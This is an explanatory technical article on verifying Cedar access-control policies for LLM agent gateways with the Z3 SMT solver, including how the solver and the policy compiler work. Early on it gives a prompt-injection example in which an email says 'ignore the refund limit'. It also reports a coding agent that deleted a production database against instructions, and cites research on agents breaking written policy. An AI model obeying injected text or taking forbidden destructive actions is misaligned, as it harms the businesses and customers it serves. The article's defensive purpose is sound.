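# Using the Z3 SMT Solver to Verify Access-Control Policies for LLM Agents

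## Access-control policies for AI agents and the questions a solver answers

An access-control policy is a set of rules about who may do what to which resource. Computer systems have long used these policies to control what people and programs can do, and companies now write them for AI agents too. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or pay a refund. Policies contain mistakes, as all code does, and a mistake in an agent's policy can allow an action that its author meant to forbid.

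An SMT solver can find such mistakes before the policy goes into use. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, the problem of deciding whether any values make a logical formula true when the formula may involve data such as numbers, strings and sets. Once a program has translated a policy into a formula, the solver can check every possible request at once, and either prove that a property holds for all of them or return a request that breaks it. Z3, from Microsoft Research, and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the open-source policy language Cedar with this kind of checking in mind.

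### How an agent acts, and why its prompt does not bind it

An LLM only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to action. The developer gives the LLM a list of tools and the format of their inputs. The LLM then produces a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. The developer's program runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This cycle repeats until the LLM stops making tool calls. In the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool call is a short message with the method "tools/call", a name and a set of arguments. An AWS tutorial gives a typical example in which the tool processes refunds and the arguments are an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product".

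Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with a tool like that. The agent may pay refunds of up to $100 on its own. Larger refunds need an employee's approval, and the shop pays no refund on a disputed order. The easiest way to impose these rules is to write them into the agent's prompt.

An LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates the shop's instructions from other text. In a prompt injection attack, a customer's email might contain the sentence "ignore the refund limit", which the LLM processes in the same way as the limit itself. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should put non-LLM safeguards on what the system can do. Baracaldo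 (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls prompt-only rules "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Agents can also break policy without an attacker. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work with a written company policy in the prompt. Of the agent's calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the airline rules that the researchers had encoded, and 30.8% broke the retail rules. The airline figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of a clause about asking the customer for confirmation. The LLM had 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

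Larger LLMs also make compliance errors. When Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, added a second LLM to check the agent's compliance on the airline tasks, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose by 12 points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own robustness figure for injection attacks that arrive through outside content. The score is high, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

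An LLM sometimes lacks the information it needs to follow a policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases where the deciding fact never appears in the agent's context, as could easily happen with a dispute flag in the shop's order database. The tools may not block the violation either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines benchmarks in which some tools run any well-formed call, whatever the written policy. With such tools, the forbidden refund would go through and the transcript would show no sign of a violation.

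### The gateway

All of the agent's actions pass through the program that runs its tool calls, so that is the natural place to check them. A gateway is a program outside the agent that receives each tool call and enforces the policy on it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the LLM as an untrusted actor, which cannot enforce its own limits. Checks inside each tool would be more reliable than instructions in a prompt, but they would spread the security logic across many pieces of code, making it hard to audit. Yu and colleagues note that the principle of checking every access is much older than LLMs.

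They also found that putting a gateway in front of the same LLM cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls on the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Each decision took microseconds and needed no LLM. But a gateway governs only the traffic that goes through it, so an agent with another route to the payment system, such as a stored password and a command line, can bypass it.

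### Permit, forbid and the default

A request in Cedar has four parts. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to act on, and the context holds further details. For the refund agent, the principal is the agent, the action is paying a refund, and the resource is the order. The context contains the amount and whether an employee has approved the refund. Named objects such as the agent and the order are entities, which can have attributes, such as a flag for disputed orders. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, divides requests differently. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds all the tool's arguments.

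The shop's policy then needs two rules, where `||` means "or":

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 || context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { resource.disputed };
```

According to its documentation, Cedar denies any request that satisfies a forbid rule. It allows any other request that satisfies at least one permit rule, and it denies requests that satisfy no rule.

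The $750 refund fails without an approval because no permit rule applies. An $80 refund on a disputed order satisfies the permit rule but fails because it also satisfies the forbid rule, and a forbid overrides any permit. A call to another tool, such as one that cancels orders, fails because no permit rule covers it. This design makes policies easier to read because only permit rules can grant access, and permit rules added later can't override a forbid rule. AWS suggests using a forbid rule with no conditions as an emergency switch that shuts off every tool.

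If a rule refers to an attribute that the order's record lacks, Cedar skips that rule. Skipping a permit rule can only remove access, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule would have blocked. For example, the $80 refund would go through if the `disputed` flag were missing from the order's record. Cedar's designers chose this behavior because denying a request whenever any rule causes an error would let one faulty new rule shut down a working application. Cedar reports the errors, so an application can still refuse the request. Developers can also supply a schema, which declares the entity types, attributes and actions that policies may mention. Cedar can then catch many such errors before the policy goes live.

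The source of the data also matters. The LLM writes the amount, so it could be any value, but the approval and the dispute flag must come from the shop's own records. If the LLM could set `approved` itself, the limit would be no more binding than an instruction in the prompt.

### One request, or all of them

A gateway enforces a policy exactly as written, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues had an LLM turn written policies into gateway rules. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user had authenticated. No conversation could get past that point. Yu and colleagues found this and the other structural defects without a solver, by simply checking each rule against the list of tools.

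Other mistakes appear only when rules combine. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, the rules block all refunds for gold customers.

The gateway performs policy evaluation, which means deciding whether to allow one concrete request. Policy analysis checks whether a property holds for all requests a policy could receive. Evaluating every possible request one by one would take too long, even for a policy of two rules. AgentCore turns a whole-number argument into a Cedar `Long`, a 64-bit integer with 2⁶⁴ possible values. The approval and the dispute flag can each be true or false, which gives 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁹. At a million evaluations a second, trying them all would take about 2.3 million years. This count leaves out text such as the reason for the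 refund, where 20 lower-case letters alone allow about 2 × 10²⁸ strings.

A tester would instead pick values likely to expose an error, such as 100 and 101. That works as long as the tester can guess where the policy goes wrong. Guessing gets harder as the policy grows, because each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, and thirty conditions produce more than a billion.

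### The solver's basic move

A solver works on the conditions themselves. The refund policy amounts to this formula:

```
allowed = (amount ≤ 100 or approved) and not disputed
```

Say the shop wants to be sure that the gateway never lets through a refund on a disputed order. The analyst asserts the policy together with the negation of that property, which is that the gateway allows some refund on a disputed order:

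```
allowed and disputed
```

The solver checks whether the policy and the negated property can both be true. They cannot, because the policy requires "not disputed" and the negated property requires "disputed", whatever the amount. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", and this one answer covers all 2⁶⁶ combinations.

A second property fares worse. The shop expects every refund without approval to be between $1 and $100. The negation is:

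```
allowed and not approved and (amount < 1 or amount > 100)
```

This time the solver returns "satisfiable" and an assignment of values that makes the formula true. Logicians call such an assignment a model, a term unrelated to language models. Here the assignment might be an amount of −5, no approval and no dispute. It is a counterexample because it describes a request for which the policy lets the agent pay a refund of minus five dollars. The payment system might reject that refund, or it might charge the customer. Tests with amounts of 99, 100 and 101 would not have revealed the problem. The fix is to require an amount of at least 1 in the first half of the permit rule's condition.

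A solver can also return "unknown", when it can neither find a suitable assignment nor show that none exists.

The solver can use the same method to check whether a rule can ever apply, given only the rule's conditions. In an AWS example, a permit rule requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no request can satisfy; the author had meant "or". To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one denies. In another AWS example, a permit rule for bulk discounts excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. Although the edit adds a condition, it makes the policy more permissive, so an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old version blocked, now gets the discount.

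The reliability of these answers depends on the translation as well as the solver. An analysis is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. Checking only amounts from 0 to 1,000 would be unsound for the rule that refunds must never be negative, because it would miss the refund of minus five dollars. An analysis is complete if every counterexample it reports is real. Translating "amount ≤ 100" and "amount ≤ 500" into two unrelated true-or-false variables would make the analysis incomplete, because the solver could report an impossible refund that is at most 100 but more than 500.

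A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no for every question in the class. Formulas that add and compare whole numbers and join these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not" are decidable. Some richer classes of formulas are undecidable, so no solver can answer all of them correctly. Even when a question is decidable, a solver can take a very long time to answer it.

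### From SAT to SMT

Researchers developed these methods on XACML, an XML-based standard for access-control policies, years before LLM agents existed. An early tool, Margrave (2005), represented policies as decision diagrams. *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) translated them into formulas with only true-or-false variables and gave the negated property to a SAT solver. Across 14 properties of three policies, solving never took more than about 15 milliseconds, but producing the formula could take five seconds. Numbers and strings were hard to express this way. Hughes and Bultan had to cap the number of values each attribute could take, so their tool could miss errors, and they replaced comparisons such as "age < 18" with free variables, so it could also raise false alarms. SMT solvers handle numbers directly. Arkoudas, Chadha and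 Chiang (2014) reduced both policy evaluation and policy analysis to SMT in their own framework, and *Analysis of XACML Policies with SMT* (Turkmen, den Hartog and colleagues, 2015) used Z3 to analyze XACML policies. Checking whether one small policy refined another took 12 variables in SMT, while the true-or-false version took 591 with 100 values per attribute and 2,191 with 500. The SMT check took about 10 milliseconds, while three SAT solvers took from 3 seconds to more than 100 on the larger true-or-false version. On four realistic policies, the largest with about 300 rules, most queries finished in under 100 milliseconds, though listing the differences between two versions took up to 3 seconds. The page for their software, *XACML-SMT Tool*, lists string manipulation as unsupported.

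## How Z3 decides whether a formula can be true

Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed Z3 at Microsoft Research to check computer programs. The first version dates to 2007, and its first users were other Microsoft tools that verified code or generated test inputs (de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger, slides, 2016). De Moura and Bjørner introduced the solver to other researchers in a short conference paper, *Z3* (2008). Microsoft opened the source code in 2015.

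People later applied Z3 to access control. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, published an account of a Z3 prototype that analyzes Teleport's own access rules. The account also mentions two larger uses: Microsoft analyzes its Azure cloud's firewalls with Z3, and AWS built a policy analyzer called Zelkova on Z3.

Z3 reached version 5.0 in July 2026. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* for that version list a solver for finite sets, a new method for comparing regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and many fixes. The Python package's page, the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library*, lists seven later releases, up to version 5.4.1 on November 11.

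### Atoms and clauses

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its gateway could ever allow a refund of more than $500 that no employee has approved. The answer should be no, because the limit for unapproved refunds is $100. As before, the analyst asserts the policy together with the bad case:

```
(amount ≤ 100 or approved) and not disputed
and amount > 500 and not approved
```

Z3 begins by separating the logical structure of the formula from its content. The smallest parts that can be true or false are called atoms, and Z3 replaces each of them with a true-or-false variable. Here A stands for "amount ≤ 100", B for "amount > 500", M for "approved" and D for "disputed". The formula then becomes four clauses, all of which must hold:

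```
A or M
not D
B
not M
```

A clause is a single variable, a negated variable, or several of these joined by "or". Rewriting a formula as clauses could make it exponentially longer, so Z3 introduces an extra variable for each compound part, along with a few clauses that define it. The list of clauses then grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

### The search

Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues explain in *Z3 Internals (Draft)* that the default engine combines a SAT solver, which works only on the true-or-false variables, with theory solvers, which handle particular kinds of data such as numbers. The SAT solver treats A and B as unrelated variables.

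The SAT solver starts with propagation, which means filling in every value that the clauses force. The last three clauses each contain one variable, so D must be false, B true and M false. With M false, the clause "A or M" can hold only if A is true. All four variables now have values and every clause holds. A plain SAT solver would stop here and return "satisfiable".

Z3 passes the assignment to the arithmetic solver, which finds that no amount is both at most 100 and more than 500. The solver returns a new clause, "not A or not B", which means that the two atoms cannot both be true. This clause holds for every number, so adding it can't change the answer to the query.

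Z3 then traces the conflict back to its causes. The clause "A or M" forced A to be true. Combining that clause with "not A or not B" gives "M or not B". B must be true, so M must be too, but the fourth clause forbids M. Z3 made no choices that it could undo, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". The gateway can't allow any unapproved refund of more than $500, whether or not the order is disputed.

Most queries also require choices. Bjørner (2025), in *SMT Solving Fundamentals*, works through a small example:

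```
x ≥ 0,   y = x + 1,   (y > 2 or y < 1)
```

For example, x could be a refund and y the same refund plus a one-dollar fee. The first two atoms must be true, but nothing forces either half of the "or". The SAT solver makes a provisional choice, called a decision, and sets "y > 2" to false. Propagation then makes "y < 1" true. The arithmetic solver finds that x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y < 1 can't all hold, even without "y ≤ 2", so it leaves that atom out of the conflict and returns a clause that rules out the other three being true together. The SAT solver undoes its decision. The new clause forces "y < 1" to be false, so "y > 2" must be true, and the arithmetic solver accepts values such as x = 2 and y = 3.

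A learned clause rules out more combinations when it leaves out irrelevant atoms. The clause "not A or not B" rules out every combination in which A and B are both true, however many other conditions the policy has, so the solver can cover every request without listing each one. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, but learned clauses often make it much faster.

Theory solvers can also act before the assignment is complete. In the refund query, the arithmetic solver could infer that A is false as soon as B becomes true. The SAT solver would then reach the contradiction through "A or M" without trying the impossible pair. Bjørner and colleagues call the whole design CDCL(T), for conflict-driven clause learning with a theory T.

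### The theories that policies need

The SAT solver handles the "or"s, so a theory solver mostly only has to check whether a plain list of atoms can all be true together. How it checks this depends on the kind of data.

Many rules compare objects, for instance to check that a customer owns an order. Z3 handles these comparisons with a theory of equality and uninterpreted functions. An uninterpreted function is one about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It suits attributes such as the owner of an order, where the solver needs no rule for computing the value. Bjørner and colleagues give this example:

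```
a = f(f(a)),   a = f(f(f(a))),   a ≠ f(a)
```

The solver uses a procedure called congruence closure, which puts terms that must be equal into the same group. Take the atoms f(f(a)) = a, f(f(f(a))) = a and f(a) ≠ a. If a is Ann and f means "manager of", then Ann is her manager's manager and her manager's manager's manager, but she is not her own manager. The two equations place a, f(f(a)) and f(f(f(a))) in one group, while f(a) starts alone. Since a equals f(f(a)), applying f to both gives equal results, so f(a) equals f(f(f(a))) and joins the group. This makes Ann her own manager, which contradicts the third atom.

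Linear arithmetic covers sums of variables, each multiplied by a constant. For a condition such as "amount + shipping ≤ 100", Z3 creates a new variable, `total`, and records the equation total = amount + shipping. During the search, it changes only the variables' upper and lower bounds. If one atom requires an amount of at least 60 and another requires shipping of at least 50, the total must be at least 110, which violates its upper bound of 100. The simplex method, a standard optimization technique, finds such conflicts by adjusting the values until they all fit their bounds or an equation makes that impossible. Z3 calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't produce a wrong answer.

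Z3 needs extra steps when variables must be whole numbers. If simplex gives such a variable the value ½, Z3 splits the search into one branch where the variable is at most 0 and another where it is at least 1. It can also reject some equations by divisibility. For example, 3n + 5 = 0 has no whole-number solution because 3 doesn't divide 5. Formulas that multiply two variables are much harder to solve. Z3 tries a series of quick checks on them before it turns to a complete method for polynomials over the real numbers.

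Z3's whole numbers have no largest value, but computers usually store numbers in a fixed number of bits, as with Cedar's 64-bit `Long`. Bit-vectors represent these numbers exactly, including what happens when a result doesn't fit. With two bits, the possible values are 0 to 3, and 3 + 1 wraps around to 0. Z3 translates bit-vector operations into true-or-false formulas, which is called bit-blasting. For the two-bit condition x + y ≥ 2, it writes out the addition bit by bit. The low bits produce a carry if both are 1. The high bit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of the two high bits and the carry are 1, and the condition holds exactly when that high bit is 1. The SAT solver then decides whether the resulting formula can be true. Bjørner and colleagues report that this works well for 32-bit arithmetic, but that Z3 has difficulty with the 256-bit numbers in some blockchain programs.

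Reasoning about strings combines several kinds of reasoning, because a string's length is a whole number and patterns can match strings of any length. Teleport's example compares two regular expressions, `(ab)*a` and `a(ba)*`, where the star means any number of repetitions, including none. Both match a, aba, ababa and so on. When Teleport's program asserted that the expressions were different, Z3 returned "unsatisfiable", which proves that they are equivalent.

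Z3 uses derivatives to handle regular expressions. The derivative of an expression for a letter is the expression that the rest of the string must match after that letter. Neither of Teleport's expressions matches the empty string. After the letter a, both allow the string to end or to continue with b. After that b, the rest of the string must match the original expressions again. Any other letter at either point rules out a match under both. Two comparisons are therefore enough to show that the expressions match the same strings, whatever their length. The comparison method that Z3 added in version 5.0 relies on this kind of argument for expressions without variables.

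Derivatives also work for "matches both patterns" and "does not match this pattern", so an analyst can search for a string that a new rule accepts and the old one rejects. According to Teleport, AWS had trouble with Z3's support for regular expressions when it built Zelkova, before 2018, and wrote its own extension. Teleport built its prototype after years of improvements to that support. The prototype included a translator from Python's regular expressions to Z3's, and Z3 version 5.0 now has its own translator.

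Policies often refer to sets, such as the groups that a user belongs to. Z3 can represent a set as an array, which is a table that gives a value for each index. Each possible member is an index, and its value is true if it belongs to the set. Two operations define arrays. `read` looks up the value at an index, and `write(t, i, v)` gives a table that holds v at index i and matches t at every other index. Teleport found Z3's sets slow to work with and used an uninterpreted function from strings to true or false instead. Analysts can also use the finite-set solver in version 5.0, although its support for some operations is still partial.

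Datatypes describe records and values that can take several forms. An order could be a record with an amount, a customer and a dispute flag, where the flag is either "missing" or "present" with a value inside. The theory doesn't define the result of reading a missing flag's value, so the solver may choose any result that makes the formula true. A translation that doesn't check whether the flag is present could produce counterexamples that no real request matches. The translation must specify what the policy language does when an attribute is missing. Cedar, for example, skips the rule.

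### Combining theories

A single rule can mix several kinds of data. Bjørner (2025), in *Combining Theory Solvers*, gives a formula that needs three theories:

```
b + 2 = c   and   f(read(write(t, b, 3), c − 2)) ≠ f(c − b + 1)
```

The arithmetic solver derives that c − 2 equals b and that c − b + 1 equals 3. The array solver can then derive that reading index b of a table that stores 3 at b gives 3. Both sides of the inequality are now f(3), so the equality solver finds a contradiction. None of the three solvers could find it alone.

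To cooperate, the solvers only need to share equalities between terms that appear in more than one theory. Working out every possible equality in advance would be slow, so Z3 has each solver build a candidate solution and checks whether the candidates agree. Bjørner and colleagues illustrate this with x = f(y − 1) and f(x) ≠ f(y), where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 1. The arithmetic solver might first produce x = 1 and y = 1. The equality solver rejects this because f(x) must equal f(y) if x equals y. The arithmetic solver then tries x = 0 and y = 1. This makes x equal to y − 1 without causing a conflict, and Z3 can complete the solution with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

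Some equalities follow directly from the equations, and finding them early reduces trial and error. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* (Bjørner and Nachmanson) describes how to detect pairs of variables that must be equal by following chains of simple equations and comparing the variables' current values. This avoids most of the arithmetic and especially helps the string solver, which depends on facts about lengths.

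### Statements about every object

Some background facts apply to all objects. For example, if x belongs to group y and y belongs to group z, then x belongs to z. Stating such a fact requires a phrase like "for every x", which logicians call a quantifier. The solver can't try every object when there are infinitely many, so it has to choose useful cases, called instances.

Z3 often chooses which instances of a "for every" statement to add by matching patterns. If the formula contains the statements that the refund agent belongs to "support" and that "support" belongs to "staff", the pattern fits, and the solver adds the instance that puts the refund agent in "staff". Z3 also uses known equalities to find matches. *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025) gives an example in which f(g(x, c)) = a for every x, together with b = c, g(c, b) = c and f(b) ≠ a. No term has the exact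 form g(x, c), but g(c, b) fits because b equals c. The matching instance is f(g(b, c)) = a. Since g(b, c) equals g(c, b), which equals b, this instance gives f(b) = a, which contradicts f(b) ≠ a.

This method, called E-matching, is good at finding contradictions, but running out of matches doesn't show that the general statement holds in the solution found so far. Z3's other main method, model-based quantifier instantiation, builds a candidate solution and looks for an object that violates the general statement. If it finds one, it adds the instance of the statement for that object and searches again. Neither method settles every formula with quantifiers, so designers of policy analyzers try to avoid them.

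### Running the query and reading the answer

An analyst can send a query to Z3 as text in the standard SMT-LIB format or build it in a programming language. In Python, the refund query looks like this:

```python
from z3 import *

amount = Int('amount')
approved, disputed = Bools('approved disputed')

s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(Or(amount <= 100, approved), 'permit')
s.assert_and_track(Not(disputed), 'forbid')
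s.assert_and_track(amount > 500, 'over_500')
s.assert_and_track(Not(approved), 'unapproved')

print(s.check())        # unsat
print(s.unsat_core())   # permit, over_500, unapproved
```

The last line gets an unsatisfiable core, which *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) defines as a subset of the labeled statements that is enough to cause the contradiction. Here the core leaves out the forbid rule, so unapproved refunds over $500 would still be impossible if the shop deleted that rule. But the shop should run the check again if someone edits the permit rule.

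A core can also help an analyst spot a check that passed for the wrong reason. Suppose the permit rule required a tier that is both "Gold" and "Platinum", the impossible condition from AWS's example. The check would then pass only because the policy allows no refunds. A minimal core would contain only the permit rule and none of the statements about the refund, which should make the analyst suspicious. Z3 doesn't always return a minimal core by default, but it has a setting that removes unnecessary statements.

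Now suppose the policy's author types 1000 instead of 100. In SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before its arguments, the query becomes:

```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(declare-const disputed Bool)
(assert (or (<= amount 1000) approved))
(assert (not disputed))
(assert (> amount 500))
(assert (not approved))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The SAT solver goes through the same steps as before and sets the first atom to true. This time the arithmetic solver has to find an amount between 501 and 1,000, which is easy. Z3 answers "sat" and can return this model:

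```
amount = 501, approved = false, disputed = false
```

The shop can confirm the mistake by running this request through its gateway. Z3 returned 501 because the simplex method tends to place variables at their bounds. Bjørner and colleagues explain that counterexamples therefore often lie at the edge of the problem. The analyst can instead ask Z3 for the largest possible amount. It would return 1,000, which makes the typing error easy to spot. A loop that excludes each model after printing it would list all 500 bad amounts.

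A model has to satisfy only the constraints the analyst wrote down. Teleport ran into this when it used its translated rules to check whether a particular user could reach a particular server. Its formula stated which labels the server had but not which it lacked, so Z3 chose the set of all strings for the server's labels, and Teleport had to add the missing restrictions. Checking single requests is still useful because the developer can test the translation by comparing the results with the real system's decisions.

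A shop will usually have many questions about the same policy. Z3 lets a program assert the policy once, then add each question, get the answer, and remove the question before adding the next.

Z3 may also answer "unknown", either because it reached a time limit or because its methods don't fully cover the reasoning the formula needs, as can happen when the formula contains quantifiers or multiplies variables. A policy checker should treat "unknown" as a failed check, because a bad request may still exist. Rewriting the formula can help. Teleport warns that a small change to a formula can determine whether Z3 answers in under a second or, in practice, never finishes.

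Z3 has bugs. Version 5.0 corrected several unsound steps, including one in the string solver and others in the simplification of formulas before the search. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is more dangerous than a wrong model, because a model can be checked by running its request through the policy, while "unsatisfiable" comes with no request to try. Z3 can record the steps of its proof for a separate check, but Bjørner and colleagues note that its built-in checker doesn't yet cover some of the steps for whole numbers or for variables multiplied together.

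## How a Cedar policy becomes a formula

An analyst can write the formula for a two-rule refund policy by hand, but a policy with fifty rules and nested customer groups needs a symbolic compiler, a program that translates policies into formulas with the same meaning. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presented such a compiler together with the language. The language limits what rules can express so that the translation can be exact. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a version of the compiler that covers the whole language and is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs.

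### What a rule means

A Cedar rule begins with its effect, which is permit or forbid. The scope follows in parentheses and can restrict the principal, action and resource to a named entity or to the members of a group. Further conditions go in `when` and `unless` clauses. Cedar joins all of these with "and", after negating the `unless` clauses, to get a single expression. The permit rule for refunds becomes:

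```
action == Action::"payRefund" && (context.amount <= 100 || context.approved)
```

A request satisfies the rule if this expression is true.

Expressions can compare, add and subtract whole numbers, match text against patterns with a `*` wildcard, and test what a set contains. The operator `has` tests whether an attribute is present, and `in` tests whether an entity is a given group or belongs to it, directly or through other groups. Evaluation always ends because Cedar has no general loops, and the order of the rules makes no difference because a rule cannot change any data.

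The order of conditions within a rule can matter. Cedar evaluates `a && b` from left to right and stops if `a` is false, so an error in `b` then has no effect. If the order is `b && a`, the same request causes an error and Cedar skips the rule. An exact translation has to reproduce this behavior.

Before translation, Cedar's type checker checks each rule against the schema, once for every combination of principal type, action and resource type that the schema allows. Cutler and colleagues use the example of a to-do list application in which one rule lets a list's readers view it. The rule first tests that the action is viewing a list, and only then tests `principal in resource.readers`. When the action is creating a list, the resource is the application itself, which has no readers. The type checker determines that the action test fails, so it skips the rest of the rule instead of wrongly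 reporting an error.

The symbolic compiler also handles one combination at a time, so it knows the type of every value. A question about a whole policy becomes one query per combination. A document-sharing example that Torlak tested has 11 combinations.

The type checker also insists that a rule test for an optional attribute before reading it. Suppose the shop's schema declares the dispute flag optional. The type checker would then reject the original forbid rule, which reads the flag without a test. The shop could write this instead:

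```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
unless { resource has disputed && !resource.disputed };
```

The new rule blocks a refund unless the order's record shows no dispute. It therefore blocks an $80 refund that the original rule allowed on an order with a missing dispute flag.

### Unknown requests and unknown data

An analysis has to cover every request and every state of the shop's data, so the compiler replaces the actual values with unknowns.

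The principal, the resource and the context each become a constant, which in SMT means a single unknown value that the solver may choose. The shop's data becomes a set of uninterpreted functions. One maps each order to a record of its attributes. Another maps each user to the set of all groups that contain the user, directly or through other groups. These functions can represent any database that fits the schema.

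The types translate as follows:

| In Cedar | In the formula |
|---|---|
| `Bool` | a true-or-false value |
| `Long` | a 64-bit bit-vector |
| `String` | a string |
| `Set` | a finite set |
| entity, such as an order | a datatype that holds the entity's ID as a string |
| record | a datatype with one field for each attribute |
| optional attribute | a field that is either `none` or `some` value |

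In the to-do list application, the condition `principal in resource.readers` becomes:

```
readers(attributes(resource))  is a member of  teams(principal)
```

The formula gets the team of readers from the list's attributes and tests whether that team is among the teams that contain the principal.

Without constraints on the group hierarchy, the solver could put team A in team B and team B in team A. Cedar doesn't allow such loops, so a counterexample that depended on one would be a false alarm. The compiler therefore adds these constraints, but only for the entities that the policy can reach.

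### Errors and the final decision

Some rules can still fail after type checking. The schema can declare that an amount is a `Long`, but the sum of two `Long` values may not fit in 64 bits, and Cedar then reports an error.

The compiler represents the result of an expression as an option, which is either `some` value or `none`. The value `none` stands for an error. Addition and "and" then work like this:

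```
x + y     none        if x or y is none, or the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits
          some sum    otherwise

a && b    none        if a is none
          some false  if a is some false
          b           if a is some true
```

The definition of `a && b` reproduces Cedar's short-circuit evaluation. If `a` is `some false`, the result is `some false`, even if `b` is `none`.

The compiler simplifies terms as it builds them. For example, `context.amount <= 100` can't fail when the schema requires the amount, so the formula needs no case for `none`. Torlak reports that, during development, the Lean proofs caught subtle bugs caused by these simplifications and by the handling of errors.

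Finally, the compiler combines the rules into one true-or-false formula for the decision:

```
allowed = at least one permit rule equals "some true"
          and no forbid rule equals "some true"
```

A rule that gives `some false` has the same effect here as one that gives `none`, because neither equals `some true`. This matches Cedar's authorizer, the program that makes the real decisions. In version 4.11, the authorizer can handle an error only by skipping the rule that failed.

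### From a course policy to a counterexample

Torlak follows a small policy through the whole process. An online learning platform lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

The schema requires every course to have a level, which is a string. Courses can belong to categories, and categories can belong to other categories. The attribute for a user's premium plan is optional. The only action is a user taking a course, so there is only one combination of types to analyze.

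The analysis checks whether the policy denies every request, which would probably be a mistake. To do this, the solver searches for a request that the policy allows.

Much of the rule disappears in translation. The action is always "take", so the test on it is true. The rule places no condition on the user. A course can't be the same entity as a category, so `in` reduces to a membership test, and reading the level can't fail because the schema requires it. With simplified names, the main part of the query is:

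```
(assert (and (set.member CS (categoriesOf course))
             (= (level (attributesOf course)) "100")))
```

Here `course` is an unknown constant, while `categoriesOf` and `attributesOf` are uninterpreted functions. Two more assertions cover the hierarchy. The first is that the category CS doesn't contain itself, and the second is that if the course belongs to CS, it also belongs to every category that contains CS.

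The solver answers "satisfiable" and returns this model:

```
course                    = "Lean 101"
categoriesOf any course   = {"CS", "All"}
level of any course       = "100"
categoriesOf any category = {"All"}
```

A solver describes an uninterpreted function as a table with a default value for unlisted inputs. The query involves only one course, so a default is enough, and the model gives every possible course the same level and categories.

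The last line of the model puts the category "All" inside itself. The constraints didn't prevent this because the policy never mentions "All". Reporting the model as it stands would be wrong, since no real Cedar data could look like that. The model also has infinitely many courses, while a real database is finite.

Torlak's counterexample extractor corrects both problems. It keeps the solver's group memberships for the entities that the policy can reach, Lean 101 and CS, and gives every other entity an empty set of groups, so "All" no longer contains itself. It also drops every entity that doesn't appear in the policy, the request or the remaining data. The result is a concrete request, in which a user named Alice asks to take Lean 101, and a small database, in which Lean 101 is a level-100 course in CS and CS belongs to "All".

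Torlak's example also has a forbid rule, which blocks users without a premium plan from taking courses in the category "Premium". With both rules, the formula for the decision is:

```
allowed = (CS in categoriesOf(course) and level(course) = "100")
          and not (Premium in categoriesOf(course)
                   and premiumPlan(user) = none)
```

The decision now depends on the user, because the forbid rule tests one of the user's optional attributes. The policy still allows Alice's request, since Lean 101 isn't a premium course. If the platform made it one, Alice would need a premium plan to take it.

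### Five standard analyses

Torlak verified five analyses that an AWS service runs. In the table below, A stands for the formula "policy set A allows the request", and B stands for the corresponding formula for policy set B. The solver receives the formula in the last column along with the constraints on the hierarchy.

| Analysis | Property | Formula to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | A allows no request | A |
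| Allows all | A allows every request | not A |
| Implies | B allows every request that A allows | A and not B |
| Equivalent | A and B allow the same requests | (A and not B) or (B and not A) |
| Disjoint | A and B never allow the same request | A and B |

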